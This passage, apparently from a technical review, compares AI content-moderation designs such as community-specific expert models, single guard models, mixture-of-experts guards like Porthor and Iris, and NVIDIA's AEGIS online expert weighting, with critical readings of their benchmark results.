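| Single model, pooled data | 65.6 | 63.4 |

When one expert usually decided, the team performed about as well as a single model, slightly better with Mistral and slightly worse with Llama. Most of the gain appeared only when several experts contributed. Using all the experts worked better than selecting some of them, though the classifier was of some use in selection. With only one or three experts, it beat the similarity method by about 4 points.

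Voting helps when the models make different mistakes, and training them on different subreddits may have encouraged that. Goyal and colleagues could have tested this by training seven models on the pooled data with different random seeds and letting those vote. Without this control, the gain might come from having seven models instead of one. Running all seven also takes about seven times as much computing as running one model of the same size.

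### Flagging everything would score 67

The main test sets contain equal numbers of removed and kept comments. A system that flagged every comment would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 66.7. This is higher than either single model's score and level with the norm experts'. (Goyal and colleagues call their measure micro F1, but their precision and recall figures show that it is the ordinary F1 for removed comments.)

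With similarity weights, the Mistral version of the norm experts averaged 67 across the 30 subreddits, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. This steadiness now looks less impressive, because indiscriminate flagging would produce the same pattern.

The next table also shows how often each system flagged comments that moderators had kept, estimated from precision and recall. It uses the Llama teams with similarity weights and the weighted sum. The figures for kept comments and accuracy are approximate because they come from averages over subreddits.

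| System | Removed comments flagged | Kept comments flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community experts | 73% | 43% | 65% | 67 |
| Norm experts | 80% | 71% | 55% | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 12% | 66% | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 8% | 65% | 52.1 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 66.7 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were about as accurate as the Llama community experts. Their F1 scores were much lower because they flagged fewer comments, and F1 on a balanced test tends to be higher for models that flag more. Newer models have replaced both, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a team would do against a current general-purpose model.

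Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their teams flag too many comments, and suggest using the norm experts only to select comments for human review. That could still create a lot of work. They cite an estimate that 6% to 7% of Reddit comments violate norms. If the rate is 6.5%, only about one in ten flags from the Llama community experts would be correct, given those experts' error rates.

Goyal and colleagues also tested the community team's best and worst subreddits with the share of removed comments reduced to 5% and 10%. At 5%, the voting Mistral team had a higher AUC than the single Mistral model on both r/Overwatch (0.90 against 0.85) and r/hillaryclinton (0.71 against 0.66). AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so this is better evidence of a real advantage than the F1 scores are. However, in the same results, the single model's AUC on r/Overwatch is 0.85 in the comparison with the voting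 team but 0.71 in the comparison with the weighted-sum team. These figures should match, because a single model has no votes to combine, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

The comments are also about a decade old. Because the training and test comments come from the same nine months, the experiment cannot show how well either design performs as slang and rules change.

### Single models with local rules and past decisions

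MoMoE had no information about where a test comment came from, so it could not have treated an insult on r/RoastMe differently from the same insult elsewhere. Its test mostly measures how far shared norms carry over to new communities. Another option is to give one model the rules of whichever community it is moderating.

In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to identify which community rule a comment breaks. Both take the comment and the community's full list of rules as input. One marks the passage of the list that contains the broken rule, and the other scores every rule and picks the best match. The training data came from 2,264 subreddits and 413 communities on Lemmy, a Reddit-like network with public moderation logs. Both models did worse on communities and rules absent from training, but still did better than earlier classifiers. The study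 did not compare them with a team of community-specific models, so it is unknown which approach transfers better.

Past decisions can supply what the written rules leave out. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested this on PluRule in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, using Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability instead of text. They gave Jev the rules, then added the five most similar past decisions from the same subreddit.

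| Jev on PluRule | Rules only | Rules and past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Six large communities, accuracy | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Six large communities, violations matched to the right rule | 37.1% | 62.3% |
| Full test set, accuracy | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Full test set, violations matched to the right rule | 35.3% | 43.9% |

Many communities in the full test set had few past decisions, which may explain the smaller gain there. Laya, a second model of the same type, hardly benefited. It lost 1.4 points in the large communities and gained 1.4 on the full set.

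Jev scored even higher on the full set, 58.3%, when it was given past decisions without the complete list of rules. But it did so by answering "no rules broken" most of the time, and it matched only 26.5% of violations to the right rule. PluRule's accuracy score favors models that flag too little, much as MoMoE's F1 favors models that flag too much.

Like a community expert, this method needs a record of local decisions, which a new community doesn't have. But the community can add decisions one at a time, without training a model.

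Reddit is adopting Rules Hub, a tool that uses AI to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a subreddit's rules, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Moderators choose whether it flags suspected violations or removes them automatically. More than 700 communities had taken part in testing by August 2026.

### The Bluesky study

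*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) used four sets of 1,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that makes its posts and moderation labels public. Many of the posts included images.

| Set | Selection | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random sample of all posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful | 83.7% |
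| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that closely resemble the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts from verified organisations | 0% |

Two of the researchers judged each post under Bluesky's published definitions, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers' judgments therefore serve as the correct answers. They disagreed with Bluesky on about a sixth of the posts it had labelled harmful, which they considered safe.

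Majumdar and colleagues tested ten open-weight and two closed general-purpose models under four versions of the policy. The shortest only defined the labels. The others added Bluesky's community guidelines, detailed rules for each label, or both. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an F1 of 60 on the random posts, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had 52, and GPT-5.6 Terra had 41. Bluesky's own moderation raised no false alarms but caught only 12% of the unsafe posts, so its F1 was 22. The random set has only about 25 unsafe posts, so each one changes recall by about 4 percentage points.

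The best model, Gemini, did about as well with examples as with the full policy. It scored 59 when given ten typical posts for each label, but this cost 2.7 times as much. Across ten models, the average false-alarm rate was 13.6% with typical examples and 28.7% with the examples most similar to each new post.

Mazzoni and Failla found the opposite with Jev on a text version of the same posts, where five similar examples raised its AUC from 0.902 to 0.940. The source of the examples may explain the difference. Mazzoni and Failla took theirs from the benchmark itself, where the same researchers had labeled both the examples and the test posts. Majumdar and colleagues took harmful examples from Bluesky's own decisions, which those researchers often disagreed with. Similar examples probably help only if their labels follow the same standard as the test labels.

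### Safety models against general-purpose models

Majumdar and colleagues also tested two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, against general-purpose models that they treat as the guards' base models.

| Model and policy | Recall, random | F1, random | F1, near-moderated | Safe set wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own policy | 42% | 14 | 53 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky policy | 50% | 24 | 58 | 4.5% |
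| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky policy | 83% | 44 | 76 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky policy | 96% | 13 | 67 | 7.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2, Bluesky policy | 88% | 35 | 75 | 1.6% |

Llama Guard performed better with Bluesky's policy but remained well behind Scout on all four sets. It often passed rude posts and non-sexual nudity that Scout flagged, even though the policy defined both. Majumdar and colleagues attribute this to training on a fixed taxonomy, which seems to have made Llama Guard harder to steer with a new one. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Llama Guard received the definitions and detailed rules without the community guidelines, and it has 12 billion parameters, far fewer than Scout.

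Shieldstral caught nearly every unsafe post but flagged 34% of the random set, almost all of it harmless. The researchers asked it ten questions about each post, one per label, and counted the post as unsafe if any score reached 0.5. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of only 4% per question would wrongly flag 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%, of safe posts. A higher cut-off might have removed many of these false alarms. Shieldstral's size may also have mattered, because it has 3 billion parameters and the Mistral model has 24 billion.

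A routed team that calls many specialists for each message faces the same risk.

### Why the Bluesky result does not count against specialists

The Bluesky study compares two generalist guards, Llama Guard and Shieldstral, with general-purpose models. It does not test dividing the work among several models, so its results do not show whether a team of specialists would do better or worse than one guard.

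Researchers could test directly which design adapts better by training ten small guards on one Bluesky label each and a single guard on all ten labels, using the same posts. They would then compare the two designs on later posts or on another platform's decisions.

The study gives a reason to choose a team's base models carefully. RouteGuard's router and specialists all started from Qwen3Guard, which had already learned one company's taxonomy. If such training makes a guard less responsive to new rules, as it seems to have done with Llama Guard, every member of a team built from that guard could have the same problem.

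## Experts inside one model: mixture-of-experts guards

The experts in a mixture-of-experts guard are parts of one network and share some of its layers, whereas each specialist in RouteGuard and MoMoE is a complete model. A routing mistake therefore has different effects in the two designs.

### How the layer works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. In a standard layer, the attention part updates each token's numbers using earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with several, called experts, and adds a gate. All the experts share the attention part.

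Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, give the usual formula for the gate. It multiplies the token's numbers by a table of learned weights to get one score per expert, then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of expert *i* = exp(score of *i*) / sum of exp(score) over all experts

The gate keeps only the *k* most probable experts. The layer runs those and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight:

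layer output = sum of (weight × expert's output) over the selected experts

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for some token, and *k* is 2. Some models use the probabilities directly as weights, while others, as in this example, first rescale the selected probabilities to add up to one. Each expert here outputs one number instead of the usual thousands.

| Expert | Score | Probability | Weight | Output | Contribution |
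|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.644 | 0.731 | 10 | 7.31 |
| B | 1 | 0.237 | 0.269 | 2 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0.087 | 0 | not computed | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0.032 | 0 | not computed | 0 |

The layer outputs 7.85. All four experts take up memory, but C and D need no computation for this token.

The next layer has its own gate, which might select C and D for the same token. In a network with 26 such layers, a 20-token message involves 520 selections, whereas RouteGuard's router makes one for the whole message.

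A wrong selection by one gate affects one token at one layer, and later layers can compensate. The gate must also send every token to some experts, whether the message is safe or not. But each expert returns only numbers for the next layer to use, so an operator cannot get a verdict from it or test it alone.

### Why an expert need not match a kind of harm

Training usually rewards any division of labour among the experts that improves the model's final output, whether or not the division matches human categories of harm.

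Developers often add a training penalty that discourages narrow experts. In the version Qiu and colleagues describe, the penalty multiplies each expert's share of tokens by the average probability the gate assigns to that expert, then adds up the products. Training aims to minimize this sum. With four experts and one selected per token, an even split gives 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25, while sending every token to one expert with certainty gives 1. An expert that handled only fraud would receive few tokens in ordinary text, so the penalty pushes the gate toward sending it other tokens too.

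The experts learn different things and are not interchangeable. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the gates' selections with random ones in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, its average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about 31 percentage points. This result does not show that any expert corresponds to a subject a person would recognise.

Iris Content Guard, from the AI company Reflection, is a moderation model whose experts are not assigned to particular harms. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) built it from a general language model with 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. They kept the 128 that received the most tokens, while taking equal numbers from each of eight groups. Simple classifiers attached to the end of the network produce the guard's 14 harm scores.

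On the company's own test of user requests, Iris had an F1 of 88.8. The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, which are also mixture-of-experts models, scored 76.5 and 74.7. Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model without experts, scored 86.1. Differences in training and policy seem to matter more here than whether a model has experts. Iris learned the test's policy during training, while the other models were given it in their prompts. Ovalle and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the experts by training a model without experts on the same data, choosing one that needs similar compute to run.

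Designers can also assign experts to chatbots rather than harms. Liang and Liao (2026), in *LS-Guard*, built a guard with one shared adapter and another for each chatbot it protects. The operator knows which chatbot is in use, so the guard doesn't need a gate to choose the adapter. For GPT-3.5, F1 was 89 with both adapters, 87 with only the shared one and 86 with only the chatbot's own. On ToxicChat, which was not in the training data, the full system scored 91.8 for the same chatbot, against 89.4 for the strongest competing guard. Liang and Liao tested the adapters separately only on familiar data, so it is unclear whether the chatbot-specific adapters contributed to the ToxicChat result.

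### Porthor: four models merged into one

Porthor is a small independent release that EryriLabs published in August 2026. It deserves attention because its developer compared it with several simpler ways of using the same models. Barnes (2026), in *Porthor*, combined four 3-billion-parameter models from the same family:

- Shieldstral, the guard from Mistral, for general moderation
- a model from OpenMed that finds personal data such as names and telephone numbers
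- a Mistral reasoning model, for policy questions and jailbreaks
- a Mistral instruction-following model, for structured output

The four models have identical shapes, so Barnes could copy their feed-forward networks unchanged into each of 26 layers as four experts. The attention layers and other shared parts are a weighted average of the instruction-following model (75%) and Shieldstral (25%). Barnes then trained the 26 gates to classify inputs by which of the four jobs they belonged to. This took about five minutes on two graphics cards. Barnes also briefly trained an adapter on the attention layers. The gates select two experts for each token.

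Porthor's gates therefore learned categories that a person chose, unlike those of most mixture-of-experts models. Part of the routing problem is also easier than RouteGuard's, because a request to extract telephone numbers looks very different from a request to judge a threat, whereas RouteGuard has to tell one kind of harm from another. But only one of Porthor's four experts came from a guard model. Porthor therefore tests whether a guard can share a network with models that do other jobs, and provides little evidence about dividing harms among specialists.

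### One decision on ToxicChat

Barnes set aside 450 items before development and used them once, with cut-offs already fixed, to test Porthor, Shieldstral alone, and a system in which a trained dispatcher chooses among the four original models. Barnes calls this last system a cascade, but it is close to a routed team.

| Sealed items | Shieldstral alone | Porthor | Four-model cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
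| ToxicChat, F1 | 81.8 | 78.3 | 69.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation, F1 | 84.1 | 84.9 | 84.5 |
| BeaverTails (chatbot responses), F1 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 80.3 |
| XSTest, safe prompts wrongly flagged | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| Personal data found, F1 | 0 | 88.4 | 78.1 |

The ToxicChat part has 100 items, nine of them unsafe, so the scores reveal the underlying counts. With nine unsafe items, the F1 formula becomes:

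F1 = 2 × caught / (9 + caught + false alarms)

Shieldstral's score must be 18/22, from nine caught and four false alarms. Porthor's is 18/23, from nine caught and five false alarms, so the 3.5-point gap between them comes from one extra false alarm. The cascade's much lower score is 16/23, from eight caught and six false alarms, which is only one more miss and one more false alarm than Porthor.

Catching all nine unsafe items doesn't establish a high recall either. A guard that catches 72% of such messages on average would still catch all nine about 5% of the time. On OpenAI Moderation, all three systems score within one point of each other, and Barnes treats differences of less than one point as ties.

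Barnes's larger development set has 300 ToxicChat items, a third of them unsafe. On these, Porthor scored slightly higher than Shieldstral, 93.5 to 92.2. After Barnes reweighted the items to match ToxicChat's natural share of about 7% unsafe, Shieldstral led 82.6 to 78.3. Porthor raised more false alarms, so which system ranks higher depends on the share of unsafe items.

The sealed items come from the same datasets as the development items Barnes used to choose the cut-offs, so they test the systems on new messages but not on messages from a new source.

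### More false alarms, and a new ability

Used alone, Shieldstral flagged the fewest of XSTest's safe prompts. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 50 safe prompts, of which Shieldstral flagged three, Porthor five and the cascade ten. Of the 150 safe prompts used in development, Shieldstral flagged 7.3% and Porthor 10%. Barnes acknowledges this weakness in Porthor and says a single well-prompted guard may be the better choice for someone concerned only with over-flagging.

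Porthor's clear advantage is in finding personal data. Shieldstral scored zero because it only answers yes or no and cannot list what it found. Porthor returns a list but can miss items. From "Call Marie at 07700 900123 before Friday." it extracted the telephone number and the day but not the name.

Porthor's 10-point lead over the cascade on this task is harder to attribute to its architecture. The cascade contains the original personal-data model, and its dispatcher recognised every request of this type on development items. But Porthor's attention layers had extra training that included personal-data examples. Giving the original model the same training would show whether putting it inside a shared network helped. An operator could also run Shieldstral and the personal-data model side by side on every message, which would need no router and less memory than Porthor's four experts.

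### Good routing with the wrong shared layers

Barnes also built a version that took its shared layers entirely from the instruction-following model instead of averaging them. Barnes kept the same experts and trained the gates the same way. These results are from the development items, which tend to overstate every system's performance because Barnes also used them to choose the cut-offs.

| Version | Job recognised correctly | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | XSTest, F1 | Personal data, F1 |
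|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared layers not averaged | 94.0% | 64.7 | 61.7 | 9.7 |
| Averaged, no further training | 94.5% | 80.9 | 81.7 | 1.1 |
| Averaged, attention layers trained further (Porthor) | 84.5% | 81.4 | 88.4 | 81.4 |
| The same, with gates trained again | 93.5% | 81.9 | 88.4 | 74.7 |

The version without averaging recognised the right job 94% of the time, but it flagged 149 of the 150 safe XSTest prompts. A different cut-off could not have fixed this, because the model usually gave safe prompts higher danger scores than unsafe ones. In an earlier set of trials, Barnes put the personal-data model's feed-forward networks into Shieldstral's shared layers, and the resulting model found none of 125 pieces of personal data. This suggests that the version without averaging failed because most of what made each model a specialist was in its attention layers, which Porthor's experts have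 to share.

Averaging the shared layers restored most of the moderation ability, but the ability to extract personal data fell even lower and recovered only after further training of the attention layers. Averaging was therefore necessary for moderation in these trials, but the released model's success depends on both steps.

More accurate routing did not make the guard better. The last version in the table identified the task correctly more often than the released version, but it was worse at finding personal data and flagged 16% of safe XSTest prompts, compared with 10% for the released version. Because the model blends two experts at every layer, a wrong first choice often does little harm. A wrong choice does more harm in a routed team, but each specialist in the team keeps the attention layers it was trained with.

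In a fourth comparison, Barnes removed routing by merging the weights of all four models into one ordinary model. The merged model scored 83.9 on OpenAI Moderation and 89.4 on XSTest, slightly higher than Porthor on both, but it was 10 points worse than Porthor on BeaverTails and detected no personal data. Barnes did not run the merged model or the version without averaging on the sealed items.

### Running time

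Porthor was the slowest of the systems Barnes timed, averaging 2.97 seconds per item, compared with 1.35 for the cascade and 0.44 for Shieldstral alone. Porthor uses 5.6 billion of its 10 billion text parameters for each token. That is less than twice as many as Shieldstral has, so the difference in parameters alone doesn't explain why Porthor took nearly seven times as long. Part of the extra time probably comes from writing out lists of personal data, while Shieldstral answers with one word. But the cascade also writes such lists, and it took less than half as long as Porthor. Selecting one expert per token instead of two reduced Porthor's time only to 2.61 seconds, so the second expert accounts for little of the delay.

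Mixture-of-experts guards can be much faster than Porthor. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one with a few billion active parameters that outputs a single token, "allow" or "block", and reuses stored computation for the long, fixed part of its prompt. At loads of 5 to 50 requests per second, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application. The two systems differ so much in output and serving setup that the speed gap reflects engineering more than the use of experts.

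Ovalle and colleagues report computation per item rather than running time. Iris needed about half as much computation as Shieldstral and a third as much as gpt-oss-safeguard, which generates its reasoning before its verdict. Iris activates 3.2 billion parameters per token, but all 28.7 billion must be in memory, which takes one large data-centre graphics card. An operator whose card has less memory might be better off with a small ordinary guard, even if it needs more computation.

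### Routing that changes a model's own answers

Other researchers have used experts and gates to make a chatbot's own answers safe. Their studies measure what a model writes in response to a harmful request, not whether a guard labels a message correctly, but they provide some evidence about routing.

Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, built SafeMoE from adapters trained on unsafe answers, one for each kind of harm. They then froze the adapters and trained gates on 800 safe, informative answers covering four kinds of harm. The idea was that unsafe answers contain useful knowledge, which the gates could learn to combine into safe advice. With 18 adapters on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged safe rose from 17.4% to 90.8%.

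SafeMoE's adapters began as experts on particular harms, but matching adapters to harms mattered little, and the gates seem to have learned a general way of answering safely. A version with only four adapters gave safe answers 86.5% of the time on average across 19 kinds of harm. On copyright, for which it had neither an adapter nor safe examples, it reached 96.0%, compared with 92.3% for the version with 18 adapters.

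In a control that bears more directly on dividing the work, Hashemzadeh and colleagues trained a single model on 8,000 safe answers, and four adapters on the same answers, with gates to combine them. On average across the four kinds of harm, 74% of the single model's answers were safe, compared with 88% of the four-adapter system's. This favours the divided system, although it also had extra parameters and a separate training stage for its gates.

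Hashemzadeh and colleagues also tested how often the gates need to select an adapter. Selecting one per token gave 84% safe answers, but selecting one for the whole answer produced mostly unsafe ones. This result is not alarming for RouteGuard, which routes whole messages, because the two systems were trained differently. Every SafeMoE adapter had learned from unsafe answers, so using any one of them for a whole answer would naturally be dangerous, whereas each RouteGuard specialist learned to give correct labels on its own.

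*CLEAR* (2026) describes a simpler system with one safety adapter and a gate that controls its strength. The gate reads the prompt once and returns a number *g* between 0 and 1, which stays fixed for the whole answer:

adjusted weights = original weights + *g* × safety adapter

At *g* = 0.1 the model behaves almost as it did before, and at *g* = 0.9 the adapter has nearly its full effect. The purpose is to avoid the loss of ability that safety training can cause on harmless requests. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model show the trade-off:

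| Version | Harmful requests that succeeded | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% |
| Safety adapter always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% |

CLEAR kept most of the safety gain and lost much less mathematical ability. But on a smaller Gemma model, it refused 9.6% of safe prompts, more than twice as many as the always-on adapter. The gate separated safe from unsafe prompts better in larger models, with its AUC rising from 0.78 on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.96 on a 7-billion-parameter one. Similarly, RouteGuard did better on familiar data with a larger router.

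Qiu and colleagues' benchmark, MoE-Bench, measures how different ways of fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models affect the harmfulness of their answers. Much of a model's safety behaviour can depend on a few experts, so it matters which parts a developer fine-tunes. The researchers froze the gates, the experts or neither during each half of training, and scored the answers with Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and a third model. OLMoE gave the least harmful answers overall when they trained everything for the first half and froze the gates for the second. Compared with freezing nothing, this lowered the Llama Guard score on controversial prompts from 0.675 to 0.600 but left the score on malicious prompts at 0.570. DeepSeek MoE, the second model they tested, scored close to zero on Llama Guard under every schedule.

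Small differences in the OLMoE results deserve little weight. The third model's published scores are identical for two different sets of prompts under every training schedule, which suggests a copying error. MoE-Bench's safety tests also don't include an ordinary model trained on the same data, so they cannot show whether having experts makes a model's answers safer.

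## Learning from feedback which model to trust

RouteGuard's router and the gates of a mixture-of-experts guard are fixed after training, so they keep choosing experts in the same way even if attackers change tactics or the operator changes its policy. An operator with several guards could instead track which ones have been right recently and rely more on those. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal of this kind from NVIDIA, uses exponential weights, a method that limits how much worse the system can do than its best expert.

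### Three versions of a whole guard

Ghosh and colleagues trained their experts on 11,000 conversations that people had labelled under one taxonomy. Annotators could label ambiguous cases "Needs Caution". Two experts started from the first Llama Guard, a defensive one trained to treat "Needs Caution" as unsafe and a permissive one trained to treat it as safe. A third expert, also defensive, started from NeMo, a general-purpose NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters. All three are generalist guards because each covers the whole taxonomy.

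The researchers did not fine-tune the experts on OpenAI Moderation or ToxicChat. NeMo has no AUPRC because it provided no probabilities.

| Guard | OpenAI Moderation, AUPRC | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | ToxicChat, AUPRC | ToxicChat, F1 | AEGIS test set, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, as released | 0.845 | 76 | 0.664 | 58 | 62 |
| Llama Guard, defensive | 0.844 | 68 | 0.699 | 64 | 85 |
| Llama Guard, permissive | 0.847 | 77 | 0.703 | 68 | 76 |
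| NeMo, defensive | – | 71 | – | 66 | 89 |

The permissive expert had the best F1 on both outside datasets, and NeMo had the best F1 on the test set that shared the experts' policy. The best expert therefore depends on the data, which is a reason to learn from feedback which one to trust. But the two Llama Guard experts rank messages almost equally well, with AUPRCs that differ by 0.003 and 0.004. The 9-point gap between their F1 scores on OpenAI Moderation comes mostly from a difference in strictness. An operator could instead use the same feedback to adjust the cut-off of a single guard.

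### How exponential weights work

The algorithm repeats a short cycle for every message:

1. Each expert has a weight, which starts at 1.
2. When a message arrives, every expert labels it safe or unsafe.
3. The system picks one expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses that expert's label.
4. An oracle supplies the correct label. It could be a compliance team or another model acting as a judge.
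5. The system reduces the weight of every expert that was wrong.

The update rule is:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

The loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and η is the learning rate. At η = 0.05, each error multiplies an expert's weight by 0.951.

Suppose that one expert is wrong 20% of the time and another 30%. After 100 messages, the worse expert has made about 10 more errors, so the better expert has exp(0.05 × 10) = 1.65 times the other's weight, or 62% of the total. After 1,000 messages, the gap is about 100 errors, the ratio is exp(0.05 × 100) = 148, and the better expert has 99% of the weight. While it learns, the system makes about 14 more errors than the better expert would have made alone.

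Those extra errors are the system's regret:

regret = expected errors of the system − errors of the best single expert

The best expert here is the one that turns out to have the fewest errors over the whole stream. For *T* messages, *K* experts, losses between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen learning rate, the standard bound is:

regret ≤ √(*T* × ln *K* / 2)

With three experts and the 1,680 items of OpenAI Moderation, the regret bound is √(1,680 × 1.099 / 2), or about 30 errors. Ghosh and colleagues let losses range from −1 to 1, which doubles the bound. The bound holds for any sequence of messages fixed in advance. It only doubles when the stream is four times as long, so regret per message approaches zero, which is why the method is called "no-regret". Using 30 experts instead of three would raise the bound only from 30 errors to 53.

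These numbers depend on every expert judging every message, so that one label scores all of them. If the system ran only the expert it had picked, it would learn nothing about the others, and a standard bound for that case is about 105 errors. *Not-a-Bandit* (2025) compared the two kinds of learning on a different task, choosing among small models that draft text for a larger one, and methods that used every model's result did better there too.

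Running all the experts and labelling every message would be too expensive, so AEGIS alternates between two phases. In adaptation rounds, it runs every expert and updates the weights until regret stabilises. It then runs only the best expert for a much longer series of compliance rounds, while staff monitor it, before the cycle starts again. The operator can add or replace experts along the way. With 500 adaptation rounds and 10,000 compliance rounds, fewer than 5% of messages need labels. But an attack that begins early in the compliance rounds could exploit the chosen expert for almost 10,000 messages unless the staff notice it.

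### The best single expert may be a poor target

Low regret means doing nearly as well as the best single expert, with no guarantee of doing better. That standard is reasonable for three competing generalists but can work very badly for specialists.

Suppose that 90 of 100 unsafe messages are harassment and 10 are cyberattacks. One specialist catches all the harassment, another catches all the cyberattacks, and neither flags anything else. The harassment specialist makes 10 errors and the cyberattack specialist makes 90, so exponential weights gradually shifts almost all the weight to the harassment specialist. The system then has almost no regret but misses nearly every cyberattack. RouteGuard's union rule would catch all 100 messages with the same two specialists.

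Keeping separate weights for each kind of message would avoid this. In *Boss LLM*, Feng, Khare and colleagues extend exponential weights in this way, with low regret for every category of prompt. They report that the mixture improved on the individual models. *Online Mixture of Experts* instead learns how much each expert's vote should count, or which committee of experts to use, so the combination can do better than any member. Both methods were designed for language models that answer questions or perform tasks. A moderation system would still have to recognise a message's category before applying the right weights, which is the same routing problem as in RouteGuard.

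### What the perturbed version does

Plain exponential weights is slow to change its mind. If the two experts in the earlier example swapped error rates after 1,000 messages, the weights would take about another 1,000 messages to become equal. Ghosh and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which they describe as adding a random draw from the Gumbel distribution to each weight. Their printed formula is different:

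new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss) + exp(−exp(−1/η))

The added term contains nothing random. At their learning rate of 0.26, it equals about 0.98 for every expert at every step.

A constant like this keeps any expert's weight from vanishing, so the system mostly reflects the last 20 or so messages and can switch quickly. It also stops the system from settling on the best expert. Each weight levels off where the average loss from errors equals the gain of 0.98, which makes the weights inversely proportional to the error rates. With error rates of 20% and 30%, the better expert gets about 60% of the weight, and the system is wrong about 24% of the time. That is 4 points more than the better expert, however long the system runs, so it would no longer be a no-regret algorithm.

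The researchers' code may well draw random numbers, since they describe averaging this version over 20 trials. The textbook version adds fresh Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each weight and picks the model with the highest total. This gives exactly the same probabilities as plain exponential weights at the same learning rate, so the noise alone would not make the system switch faster.

### A simulated stream with GPT-4 as judge

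Ghosh and colleagues tested both versions by feeding them the OpenAI Moderation samples one at a time, with GPT-4 supplying the feedback instead of the dataset's labels. Both versions approached the best expert's performance as more samples came in, and the researchers say the perturbed version does better when the best expert changes.

The experiment shows that the algorithm works as the theory predicts, but it provides little evidence about moderation quality. It used GPT-4's judgments as the standard for correctness, so the system learned which expert agreed most with GPT-4. If GPT-4 were stricter than OpenAI's policy, the system could settle on the defensive expert, whose F1 against the dataset's labels is 9 points below the permissive one's. The published scores cover only the individual experts. Even a system that always chose the permissive expert would have an F1 of 77 on this dataset,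 one point above the released Llama Guard. The 10 points it would gain on ToxicChat come from fine-tuning.

NVIDIA's later guards are single models. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents 34,248 labelled samples and an 8-billion-parameter Llama guard trained on them. The guard outperformed Llama Guard 3, which started from the same base model, and roughly matched WildGuard. Three language models still work together, but only to label training data. They vote on whether a response is safe, and the label includes every harm category that any of them assigns. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) describes one guard that uses the AEGIS2.0 taxonomy by default and can apply an operator's own policy. Computing requirements are one plausible reason for the change, because the original AEGIS experts have 57 billion parameters in total and must all run during adaptation.

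### Meta's calibrated team of risk models

Meta used a related idea on its social media platforms, with models that do specialise. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that decides which posts human reviewers should examine first. It combines many models, each estimating the risk of one type of violation. Some are trained classifiers and others are hand-written rules.

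Meta first used separate risk models for nudity, hate speech and other violations, and gave each type a fixed share of reviewers' time. This approach could not keep up as violations changed. Meta then introduced a single model for all violation types, called Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE), which improved results considerably. But WPIE was less precise on some violations than the models built for them, and it did not explore new kinds of violation enough. The next system brought back the specialised models and learned how far to trust each one.

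Scores from different risk models are not comparable, since 0.9 from one may mean less than 0.6 from another. The system therefore multiplies each score by a number learned from reviewed posts, so that the result predicts how severe a violation reviewers will find. Each risk model has several multipliers, one for each range of scores. The system also adds a bonus to the multiplier when it has few recent reviews to go on, and then takes the highest prediction:

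predicted severity = highest value, over all risk models, of (multiplier + bonus) × score

With invented numbers, a post might look like this:

| Risk model | Score | Multiplier | Bonus | Predicted severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.9 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.89 |
| Hate speech | 0.6 | 4 | 0.2 | 2.52 |
| Scams (new model) | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |

The scam model determines the post's priority because its accuracy is still uncertain. If reviewers keep finding such posts harmless, its multiplier and bonus will shrink, and the hate speech model will determine the priority instead. This method is an upper confidence bound algorithm, a common solution to the "bandit" problem of learning about options whose results are visible only after trying them.

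The system updates its multipliers every five minutes and gives older reviews less weight. Staff can also add a risk model without retraining the others. After the final of the 2021 European football championship, users sent racist emojis to Black players. Meta quickly added a rule to detect those emojis in posts about football, and the bandit used reviews to estimate how useful the rule was.

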